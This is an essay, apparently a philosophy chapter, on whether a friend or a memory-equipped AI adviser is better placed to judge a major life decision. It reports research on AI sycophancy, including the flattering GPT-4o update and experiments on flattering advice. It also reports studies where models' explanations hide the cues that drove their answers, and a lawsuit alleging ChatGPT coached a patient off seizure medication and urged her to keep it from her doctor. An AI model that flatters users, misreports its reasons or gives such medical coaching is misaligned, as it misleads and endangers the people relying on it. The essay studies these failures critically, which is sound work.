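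Maya's case is better in one way, because in five years she can tell the adviser whether it was right. By then, though, the life she chose may have shaped the standards she judges by, so being glad she went abroad might show only that her standards changed. Her answer also can't settle whether such a change is growth or a lapse.

Ruth has no answer key either, so the lack of one is not by itself a reason to prefer her, but it does affect what evidence of reliability each adviser can offer. A high accuracy score for the AI is weaker evidence than it appears, because it probably measures something other than what Maya would endorse on reflection. Ruth's knowledge of Maya's regrets is at least the right kind of evidence. When Maya said what she thought of the conference, she was judging her own choice after time had passed, knowing the facts and without a prediction in front of her to agree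 with. Grief may have coloured her judgment, and people seldom learn how the other choice would have gone, but her judgment is still closer to reflective endorsement than a survey answer is.

Other people could collect this kind of evidence deliberately. Ballantyne and Style suggest using a P4 to draft a person's instructions for future care while she can still read and correct them. Her corrections would show where the model was wrong about her, although she might also accept plausible mistakes. In a stricter test, the company would record its adviser's predictions of what volunteers will endorse and keep them hidden. It would give the volunteers several weeks, good information and someone to argue the other side, then compare their conclusions with the predictions. People could still dispute whether the volunteers had reflected well enough. None of the figures above comes from a test like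 this. Maya has two weeks and can't run one herself, but the company could do so before offering her a verdict.

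## Reciprocity between friends

Ruth and the AI adviser both know a lot about Maya, but only Ruth has let Maya know her in return. Twelve years ago Ruth turned down a job in another city to look after her mother. Maya heard about it at the time and on many evenings since, and she has noticed that Ruth defends the decision more firmly than she needs to.

Reciprocity between friends means that they care about each other, tell each other about themselves, and are open to being changed by each other. Almost every philosophical account of friendship requires the care to be mutual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, the idea of unrequited friendship makes no sense, unlike that of unrequited love.

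Aristotle distinguished friends who love each other for pleasure, for usefulness and for good character. Friends of character most clearly wish each other well for the other's own sake. They also help each other with self-knowledge, which Aristotle thought very hard to get alone. He compared a friend to a mirror in which we can see our own character. Pismenny and Brogaard, in *Vices of Friendship*, describe modern versions of this view, in which friends act as each other's models and critics. Neither friend can have much more power than the other, because the weaker one may then imitate the stronger out of intimidation. Pismenny and Brogaard doubt that true friends must improve each other, since some corrupt each other instead.

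Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argued in 1998 that comparing a friend to a mirror understates how actively friends shape each other. On their account, close friends can be very unlike each other, but they are receptive to each other's direction and interpretation. Direction means letting a friend's interests shape yours. You go to the opera because he suggests it, and you come to care about opera because he is your friend. Interpretation means letting his view of your character shape your own view of it. He admires a tenacity you had never noticed, or your fussing about fairness amuses him, and you see yourself differently and perhaps change. The self that a friend sees is therefore "at least in part, a product of the friendship".

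Cocking and Kennett also rejected what they called "the secrets view", on which friends become intimate by telling each other things they would tell nobody else. They thought it more important that friends share what they care about. The Stanford entry adds that friends trust each other's discretion and judgment about what is good for them.

It is less clear why anyone should accept a friend's direction and interpretation. Someone who accepted all of it would give up her autonomy, so people must be selective. If Maya accepts Ruth's interpretations because they are true, she could also accept true ones from a mentor or a stranger. The Stanford entry considers another answer, that other things being equal, we ought to accept interpretations because they come from a friend. But a duty to take Ruth's view seriously wouldn't make it accurate. The close-friend argument has to rely on the truth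 of the interpretations, and that doesn't exclude an AI adviser.

Cocking and Kennett's account draws attention to Maya's influence on Ruth, which the mirror comparison obscures. Maya once criticized Ruth for being hard on people who move away from their families. Ruth was annoyed for a week and then admitted it was true. Maya can also correct an AI adviser, and it may store the correction at once. But if it accepts every objection, she learns nothing from its agreement, whereas she learned something from Ruth's because Ruth often doesn't back down.

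### Discounting a friend's advice

Maya can get more out of Ruth's advice because she knows how Ruth leans. Suppose that when Maya would, on reflection, endorse staying, Ruth predicts this correctly 95% of the time. When Maya would endorse going, Ruth predicts it only 60% of the time and says "stay" the other 40%. Before asking Ruth, Maya thinks she is equally likely to endorse staying or going.

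- If Ruth says "stay", the chance that she is right is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%.
- If Ruth says "go", it is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%.

Someone who knew only that Ruth is right 77.5% of the time overall would give both answers the same weight, and so would trust "stay" too much and "go" too little. People roughly correct for this when they say "even Ruth thinks I should go".

Maya also knows where Ruth's bias comes from, because Ruth talked to her about her own mother and Maya saw how she told the story. The bias concerns ageing parents, so Maya needn't correct for it when Ruth talks about money or flats.

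An AI adviser may be biased too. It might have learned from text that praises ambition more often than staying home, or its developers might have trained it to be cautious about big moves. These influences would push its advice in opposite directions, and Maya can't tell from her conversations which of them, if either, is affecting it. The adviser can infer her moods, habits and weak points from three years of her words. She has no comparable record of it, and its account of its own reasoning may be wrong. She therefore can't correct for its bias as she does, almost automatically, for Ruth's.

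Reciprocity may also help keep Ruth honest. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002; passage reproduced by the archival research project InterPARES Trust), Russell Hardin explained trust as "encapsulated interest". On his account, I trust you because I think you value continuing our relationship, which gives you an interest of your own in taking my interests into account. Ruth hopes to know Maya for another thirty years, and careless advice now could end the friendship.

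This explanation has two weaknesses, even for Ruth. Someone who wants a relationship to last also has a reason to avoid unwelcome truths. The incentive is also weakest when the decision, such as a move abroad, might end the relationship. If Ruth cares about Maya for Maya's sake, she has a reason to be honest even if the friendship is about to fade. Aristotle's distinction between useful friends and friends of character therefore matters to advice, because Hardin's incentive could exist between people who were merely useful to each other.

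It is doubtful that an AI adviser has interests of its own that could encapsulate Maya's. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue that present AI systems have no good of their own, meaning that any needs or interests they have depend on those of something else. They conclude that a person can't be a friend *to* such a system, because there is nothing to care about for its own sake. If they are right, Hardin's account can apply only to the company, which wants Maya to keep using its product. Whether that gives the company a reason to advise her well depends on how it makes its money, which the next section discusses.

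### Therapists, confessors and books

People often trust advisers who tell them almost nothing about themselves. A client may tell a therapist things she has told no friend, without knowing whether the therapist is married, and a penitent may confess to a priest he can't see. One-sided relationships also have an old philosophical defense. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) describes an Epicurean view on which a friend is someone whose presence reduces fear and increases well-being. On this view, reciprocity is valuable but may not be strictly required. A mentor's relationship with a mentee can be morally meaningful without it, and trust comes from repeated action, with little attempt to judge inner intentions.

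These examples show that an adviser needn't confide in the person she advises. But in each case, something partly substitutes for knowing the adviser, in addition to the professional duties that a later section covers.

The doctor usually answers a narrow question, and her patient can ask another doctor with the same training. The second opinion may show that the first doctor recommends surgery too readily. The penitent may know nothing about the priest, but he can look up the doctrine the priest will apply, because the Church publishes it. If he thinks part of it is too strict, he can allow for that, much as Maya allows for Ruth's views on ageing parents. A therapist often helps a client reach her own conclusion rather than telling her whether to take a job, so the client may not be deferring at all.

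All three are also human. Maya has a fair idea of how tired, proud or embarrassed people behave, and she can apply it to a therapist she met last week. She has no such general knowledge of AI systems, and what she learned from one model may not apply to the next one.

Books seem to make an even better case against requiring reciprocity, but they give little support for deferring to an AI adviser. Maya might learn from a novel about a daughter who stayed at home that she would resent staying more than she had admitted, even though the author has told her nothing in confidence and has never heard of her. But the unequal knowledge is in Maya's favour, since she can study the book and it contains no model of her. She decides for herself whether the daughter's case is like her own. Thousands of other people have read the same text, and some have published what they think is wrong with it. An AI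 adviser gives Maya a private verdict, fitted to her, from a system she can't examine.

### Danaher's robot friend

The philosopher John Danaher argues that AI systems can be capable of reciprocity, first in an essay for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, and then in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). The highest kind of friendship is usually said to require shared values, honest self-presentation, rough equality and contact across many parts of life. Critics say a robot can't share values or present itself honestly because it has no inner life. Danaher answers that we can't access our human friends' inner lives either: "All we ever have to go on is their performance". In his view, a friend counts as sharing our values if she consistently speaks and acts as though she does and rarely gives signs of other motives, and a robot that does this equally well should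 count too.

Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, thinks this test is too easy to pass. The voice assistant on her phone will talk about dinosaurs for as long as she likes, but that hardly shows it is interested in dinosaurs or is her friend. She thinks friendship comes in degrees, however, and that a robot could have a little of it provided there is mutual goodwill.

Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, argues that friends must at some point stop performing. Her example is a gay man who passes as straight at work and decides to tell one colleague the truth, which invites the colleague to know him as a friend would. She argues that a robot can't make that invitation because it has had no experiences and any life story it told would be fiction. Meanwhile, whatever its user confides will almost always reach the manufacturer. One could dispute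 whether friendship requires this kind of openness, but the argument describes Maya's difficulty well, because much of what she knows about Ruth's judgment comes from true stories about Ruth's life.

A third reply is that we have more than behaviour to go on. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* points out that with other people we also have evidence by analogy with ourselves. When a human being has been kind for twenty years, sometimes against her own interests, the most likely explanation is that she cares. A company can train a system to be warm because users enjoy warmth, and the system would then behave warmly whether or not it had anything like care, so the same behaviour is much weaker evidence of care.

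Danaher could reply that this only restates the demand for an inner life, which he rejects. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) gives the strongest answer to him, because it accepts that an AI can behave like a friend and makes no claim about inner states. The company that provides an AI companion decides how it responds, and can change this or shut the companion down at any time, all from outside the relationship. Nobody has that combination of powers over a human friend. Ruth's employer can influence how she behaves at work, and a therapist might change her outlook, but she can resist both. Lange's examples include OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT much more flattering overnight. OpenAI called the result "too sycophantic" and withdrew the update within days.

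Danaher asked how a robot that served its manufacturer would differ from the human friends who betray us. Lange argues that a human friend has to answer for her conduct within the friendship, whereas the company stands outside it. Lange is writing about companions and why it is wrong to encourage people to treat them as friends, but a company has the same power over an AI adviser, so the adviser's track record may no longer be a reliable guide after an update.

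Most of the dispute about AI friendship concerns what the relationship is worth, which Maya doesn't need to settle. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, argues that AI systems can't reciprocate because they can't care or have good intentions. Maya could agree and still consult one, as she consults a tide table. According to Open Forum's *Artificially yours…*, Valerie Tiberius's 2026 book *Artificially Yours* lists the different reasons people value friendship and concludes that a chatbot could satisfy some of them but not others. A chatbot might provide good advice even if it can't provide mutual love. Even if Danaher were right and the AI adviser counted as Maya's friend, she still wouldn't know which way it was biased.

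### Specifications and audits

The most important part of reciprocity for Maya's purpose is being able to know her adviser in return. Care also matters because it gives an adviser a reason to be honest, but an adviser who cared about her could still mislead her through a strong, unnoticed bias.

One possible substitute is a model specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one. Maya could use it roughly as the penitent uses published doctrine. She might learn that the developer wants its models to avoid taking sides between work and family, or to be careful about irreversible choices, and could allow for that when reading the verdict.

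But a specification describes what the developer intends, and training may produce something else. Users could not have learned from OpenAI's intentions that ChatGPT would start flattering them. A specification also wouldn't mention a bias that the developer hadn't noticed. Similarly, if Ruth had written down her principles for giving advice, she would probably have left out her tendency to defend her own decision about her mother. Maya learned about that tendency by watching her.

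Auditors could do some of the work of checking the adviser for a lean on Maya's behalf. They could invent several thousand users whose records give equal support to a career and to an ageing parent, and count how often the adviser's verdict is "go". If it is "go" for 70% of them, Maya has a reason to discount a "go" and to take a "stay" more seriously. The auditors could also change one detail, such as turning the daughter into a son, and see whether the verdict changes. Neither test requires knowing what any real user would endorse on reflection, so a lean is easier to measure than accuracy.

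Such an audit depends on the auditors' judgment of what counts as equal support, and they may have leans themselves. A system that is balanced on average may still lean one way with people who write as Maya does. The result also stops applying when the company changes the model, so she can use it only if it names the version she is using. To work out how far to discount a verdict, as in the calculation about Ruth, she would need the error rates in both directions, and those do require evidence of what people endorse on reflection. An audit might also reveal a lean but not its cause, leaving her to guess whether it applied to her.

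Even so, a substitute for this basis of trust seems within reach. For common leanings, such as favouring careers over parents, Maya might learn more from a good audit of the AI adviser than she could learn about a friend in twenty years. She would learn much less from a specification without an audit. If the company publishes neither, she can't tell whether a "go" from the AI deserves nearly as much weight as one from Ruth.

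## A stake in the person's life

If Maya takes the post, Ruth will lose the friend she eats with most Thursdays and will probably be the one who drives Maya's father to hospital the next time he falls. Ruth has a stake in Maya's life, meaning that how it goes makes Ruth better or worse off.

Having a stake in someone's life is different from caring about them, and a person can do one without the other. Caring about Maya means wanting her life to go well for her own sake, and Ruth would still want that if they never met again. The brother who would get their father's house to himself has a stake in Maya's decision, but he may give little thought to how it affects her. A retired teacher who follows her career from another country may care a great deal about her, even though her decision won't change his own life.

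Ruth cares about Maya and also has a stake in her life, and the two can conflict. If Maya would flourish abroad, Ruth's care is a reason to tell her to go, but the prospect of Thursdays without Maya is a reason to tell her to stay. Caring also creates a stake, because it hurts to watch a friend be unhappy, but that stake can't put Ruth's interests at odds with Maya's the way the dinners and hospital runs can.

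### Taking trouble and taking sides

If Maya stays and grows bitter, Ruth will live alongside that bitterness for years. This stake gives Ruth a reason to think the question over properly, find out how the father is really managing, and tell Maya things she won't enjoy hearing. Someone with nothing to lose could simply agree with whatever Maya seemed to want.

Care alone is often enough for all this, but people who care still get tired, and they dislike hurting each other. A stake is a further reason to speak up, and Maya can see it for herself. But it favours accuracy only where Ruth's interests match Maya's, and on the Thursdays they don't.

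Friendship may also distort a friend's judgment regardless of what she stands to lose. Simon Keller (2004) and Sarah Stroud (2006) argued that being a good friend can require biased beliefs. Suppose an acquaintance tells Ruth that Maya once left her father alone for a weekend after promising to stay. On their view, Ruth, as a good friend, would look harder for an innocent explanation than she would if the story were about a stranger, and would end up thinking better of Maya than the evidence warrants.

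This view is a reason to doubt premise 2 of the close-friend argument, that Ruth sees Maya's situation clearly. Maya needs to know whether she would come to resent nursing her father. If Keller and Stroud are right, Ruth may find it hard to believe that Maya would, because Ruth is a good friend.

Critics reply that friendship and good reasoning don't clash. Ruth has twenty years of evidence about how Maya treats her father, so she is right to doubt a story that a stranger would believe. She also has practical reasons to ask Maya before condemning her, but these affect how long she should investigate, not what she may conclude. *Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously* (2024) proposes replacing the supposed duty of bias with a duty to take one's friends seriously. Presumably Ruth would then have to consider Maya's account of the weekend seriously, but she wouldn't have to accept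 it.

These replies give reason to doubt that friendship requires bias. They help Maya less, because she needs to know whether friends are in fact biased, and a friend can fall into wishful thinking even if friendship doesn't require it.

The experiment with couples found that people tend to predict that their partners would choose what they would choose themselves. This projection is weak evidence that a stake distorts judgment. A husband who would want every possible treatment may assume that his wife would too, even if he gains nothing by the guess. To isolate the effect of a stake, researchers would need to compare surrogates who stand to lose from the patient's choice with surrogates who don't. Projection can also be reasonable, since couples often share values and one's own answer is a sensible starting point when one knows little else.

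In Ruth's case, projection and self-interest happen to favor the same advice, since she stayed home for her own mother and would like Maya to stay too. An adviser that has never had a mother and won't miss the dinners looks better here. People in a dispute look for a mediator with no interest in the outcome for much the same reason.

### How approval becomes flattery

If present AI systems have no good of their own, as Lott and Hasselberger argue, nothing that happens to Maya can make the AI adviser better or worse off, so by the definition above it has no stake in her life. But Maya wanted an adviser without a stake so that its advice would be unbiased, and training can bias an AI adviser towards advice she will approve of.

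The result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the cost of accuracy. Nobody has to intend it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT, and the steps show where flattery can enter:

1. The developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers.
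2. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it produce responses.
3. Reward signals score each response. They can reflect whether it is correct and safe, and also whether users like it.
4. The developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

If users like agreeable answers slightly more than challenging ones, each round of training on their preferences makes agreement a little more common, whether or not it is accurate.

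A slight preference among users can become a strong one in the model. In a common version of step 4, the developer also penalises the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer over a challenging one by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. To take invented numbers, suppose users approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 50% of challenging ones, so d is 0.1, and suppose β is 0.05. A model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 88% of the time.

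Something like this happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user response. In an earlier statement, the company admitted that it had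 "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings that developers can use for training. People preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. These results count against the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn it from them.

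The results were different for moral and personal questions like Maya's. When users made mistaken claims about these matters, raters in one collection, Chatbot Arena, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters in another collection, which sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. A company that relies on user ratings can therefore partly control how much flattery it rewards by choosing whom it asks and how.

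An AI can also learn to flatter without any user approving its answers. Developers often use a second AI model to score answers against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write such criteria for twenty attractive values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and those for "user-centricity" rewarded treating the user as the authority on her own situation. They then trained a small model on each set of criteria, and another on criteria that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, against 36.9% for the others. The gap is small, but it appeared for all twenty values. It should worry anyone building an adviser like Maya's, because treating her as the authority on her own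 values seems to be part of the adviser's job.

### What the company gains

The company behind the adviser does have interests, mainly in Maya continuing to use the product. These overlap with her good because she may leave if the advice turns out badly. But she will decide whether to keep paying long before she knows how the move has gone, and if the next decade disappoints her, she may never connect it to one conversation with the adviser.

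Ruth has a much closer stake in how Maya's life goes than the company does. If Maya is miserable in three years, Ruth suffers for it, even if Maya was delighted with the advice at the time. The company gains from Maya's delight, and Hardin's point about people who want a relationship to continue applies to it only in this limited sense.

Companies also have reasons to limit flattery. OpenAI's mistake became a big news story, and the company then promised to make sycophancy part of its launch checks. But embarrassment is a better safeguard against flattery obvious enough for millions of people to notice than against a slight lean towards what each user hopes to hear.

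### Experiments on flattering advice

The best-known experiments on this question are about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that eleven models from 2025 and earlier endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, although the forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault.

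Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. According to the preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

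People who talked to the flattering version rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. Their willingness to apologise or repair things was about half a point lower, a fall of 10%. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where belief in being right rose by 62% and 43% and willingness to repair fell by 28% and 21%. People also rated the flattering replies as better and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence.

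Participants also often described the model as objective, fair or honest, and did so about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't. Those who thought it more objective were also more affected by its flattery. Knowing that an AI adviser has no stake in her life could therefore make Maya less careful with it than she is with Ruth.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments had no neutral condition. They compared people whose adviser approved of them with people whose adviser disapproved, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one flattering conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.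 The two papers measured different things, so this result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it suggests that one conversation with an agreeable AI may do less harm than the comparison with a disapproving one implies.

The same researchers also ran a longer study, in which 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group became more inclined to seek advice from the AI relative to close friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social life, at 5.51 against 5.70. These differences are small, and nobody knows whether they grow over years.

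In their last study, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Flattery from an adviser that remembers

Maya's adviser has three years of her conversations, and this shared history was supposed to be one of its strengths. Several groups have tested whether giving a model information about its user makes it more sycophantic.

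Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that a good answer should correct, qualify or resist. They tested fourteen models released up to early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

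Results from real conversations are more mixed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 students and had five models give personal advice with and without this context. Short user memory profiles made three of the models more agreeable, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

How a system stores information about a person also affects how often it is sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares giving models extracted memories (short notes taken from earlier chats) with giving them the chats themselves. With the notes, the models were sycophantic 2.38 times as often on scientific questions and 1.55 times as often on moral ones. Summaries of the chats did less harm than the notes. A developer could therefore reduce sycophancy without discarding what Maya has told the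 adviser.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, across nine models, personal information made the language more comforting but didn't systematically change whom the models blamed in a moral conflict. Comfort, which Ruth would offer too, is harmless if the verdict stays the same.

Developers can reduce sycophancy in AI. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people sought guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic then built training examples from the situations that most often led Claude to flatter people. In relationship guidance, the next model, Opus 4.7, had half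 the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6.

The company was measuring its own product, and its classifier may miss subtle flattery. Still, a halving between one model and the next suggests that training can partly substitute for Ruth's stake, because it can reward an adviser for disagreeing when that is warranted. Leaving the matter to users looks less promising, given which AI most of the 500 participants chose.

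The benchmark results also may not carry over to real conversations. Claude models very rarely agreed inappropriately with the invented users, but Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in a quarter of real conversations about relationships. The two measures define sycophancy differently. The conversations also differ, because real users argue back and tell one side of a long story, while each invented user sent a single message.

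### Flattery about one's own values

Flattery might do more damage when answering Maya's question than any other, because she can't independently check what she would endorse, and a flattering answer is hard to tell from a true one. An answer that matches her hopes isn't itself a warning sign, since it may also be correct.

Maya would also be mistaken to treat feeling understood as evidence that the adviser knows her, though the feeling would normally reassure her. An adviser that had modelled her values well would presumably leave her feeling understood, but in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering AI produced the same feeling with no memory of earlier conversations.

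Measuring sycophancy involves the same difficulty Maya faces. Before counting an answer as inappropriate agreement, someone must decide that the user's claim should have been challenged. The researchers could decide this for invented users, but nobody can yet decide it for a claim about what Maya would endorse after careful thought. An adviser could therefore score well on every existing test and still flatter her on this question.

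"Most damage" overstates the case if it means the worst consequences, because flattery that encourages someone's delusions or talks them out of treatment can lead to their death. Some flattery is also easy to catch because Maya is torn. An honest verdict on what she would endorse should stay the same even when her wishes change between morning and evening. If she asks in two separate conversations and gets "go" at breakfast and "stay" at night, the adviser is following her mood.

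She could also describe her situation as a stranger's, since Jain and colleagues cite evidence that models are less likely to agree with a belief when it is presented as someone else's. But the adviser then couldn't use its model of her, which was the reason for asking it.

Neither test catches flattery that fits Maya's settled picture of herself. Suppose she likes to think she has always put other people first. An adviser could tell her that, after a life of doing so, she would endorse finally choosing something for herself, or that a woman so devoted would never endorse leaving. Either verdict compliments her, and she might hear the same one morning and evening for three years. Ruth, who remembers the conference, can say that Maya doesn't always put other people first.

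## Accountability for bad advice

Suppose Ruth told Maya that Maya would endorse staying, and Maya turned down the post. Two years later, her father has stopped falling, a neighbour looks in on him every day, and Maya has calmly thought the decision over more than once. She concludes that Ruth misjudged her. Ruth had assumed that because Maya regretted going to the conference, she would regret any long absence. But Maya regretted it because she missed four days with someone who was dying, and her father isn't dying.

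Being accountable for advice like this means giving reasons when challenged, suffering blame or a damaged friendship if the advice was bad, and making amends by apologising and then behaving differently.

Maya asks Ruth why she was so sure. Ruth mentions the conference, Maya explains what she actually regretted, and after some argument Ruth admits that she was also thinking of her own mother. They are distant with each other for a couple of months, and Maya takes her next family problem to her aunt. Ruth apologizes. A year later Maya asks her whether to sell her father's house, and Ruth spends an evening asking questions before she offers an opinion.

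None of this gives Maya the two years back, but she now knows where the mistake came from and can allow for it when she weighs Ruth's other advice. The prospect of such a conversation may also have made Ruth more careful when she gave the advice. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached a judgment to someone whose view they don't know. If they know the listener's view, they tend to shift towards it.

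### Reasons, costs and apologies from an AI adviser

An AI adviser can explain its verdict immediately and at any length, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. Researchers have tested this by deliberately influencing a model's answer and checking whether its explanation mentions the influence. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasoning to support it. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers biased in this way, and only one mentioned the pattern.

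Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 39%.

Other results are more encouraging. Without planting hints in the prompts, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse, and looked for cases where a model gave contradictory answers and justified both. They found this in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that when a model needed hard reasoning to use a hint, its written reasoning almost always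 revealed the hint. Models released since may do better still. But Maya's question doesn't require a long calculation, so something as trivial as which option she mentioned first could affect the model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

People also misreport their reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Ruth's first answer to Maya was incomplete too, but Maya knew enough about Ruth to press her, and what Ruth then admitted affected how she behaved the following year. Maya can't press an AI adviser in the same way, since it may agree with whatever cause she suggests.

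Earp and colleagues, who proposed the P4 (the model that would predict an incapacitated patient's wishes), give a partial answer, which is that people can judge whether a model's stated reasons are cogent and relevant. They can do this even if those reasons had nothing to do with the verdict, and it helps anyone who wants material for her own thinking. It helps less in tracing a mistake, because correcting the stated reason may leave the real cause in place.

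If present AI systems have no good of their own, blaming an AI adviser does it no harm. Training the model against bad answers could plausibly replace Ruth's fear of losing Maya, since an adviser's suffering is useful here only if it improves the advice. But the developer has to know which answers were bad. Maya took two years to find out, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. Ratings that users give straight after a conversation arrive in time, but they can teach a model to flatter.

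An AI can easily generate an apology, but a conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model, so the apology won't affect later advice unless the system saves a note about it. That note would help only Maya. The company, unlike Ruth, can correct the model for every user at once. It could also write to people who had already acted on the old advice, as a car maker does when it discovers faulty brakes. For example, if it found that one version leaned towards "stay", it could tell everyone who had received that advice from that version, provided it had kept the records.

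### Who made the commitment

Katherine Hawley's account of trust helps to explain why blaming the software seems misplaced. In "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014), she argued that trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. Distrusting her means believing that she has the commitment but not relying on her to meet it. Neither is appropriate where there is no commitment, as with the colleague who happens to bring too much lunch. Hawley added in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019) that trustworthy people avoid making commitments they may be unable to keep, so Ruth would sometimes be more trustworthy if she told Maya that she had no idea.

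An AI adviser might write that it will always be honest with Maya, but that guarantee has to come from the company, because the model can't control whether the company alters it next week. A Canadian tribunal took roughly this view in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

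Companies can avoid commitments by disclaiming them. OpenAI, for instance, stresses that its ChatGPT Health service is no substitute for professional care. This is fine in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes object to being trusted because they don't want others to count on them, and Ruth could decline to advise Maya at all. But a company invites trust while refusing the commitment if it advertises an adviser as knowing you like an old friend and then says in its terms that you shouldn't rely on it.

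The specifications that developers publish for their models look more like commitments. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who publicly announces that she intends to lose weight, which exposes her to criticism if she fails. Parents in a recent lawsuit are using OpenAI's published specification in a similar way. Their daughter, Bowen Wan, was a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days and advised her not to mention it to a doctor. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's rules don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to set a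 firm limit and should have set one here.

OpenAI has not yet answered the claims in court, and they remain unproven. Its spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said the person who died had used a model the company has since discontinued. OpenAI withdrew that model, GPT-4o, from its consumer app the day after her death.

### American lawsuits

The Wan case joins a group of claims that California's courts are handling together. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that ChatGPT fostered dependency by storing intimate details in its memory, using mannerisms that suggested human empathy, affirming users' emotions, and being available at any hour, and that users can come to treat such a chatbot as a therapist or close friend. Some of the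 features the lawyers list as defects are the ones that make an AI adviser seem comparable to Ruth.

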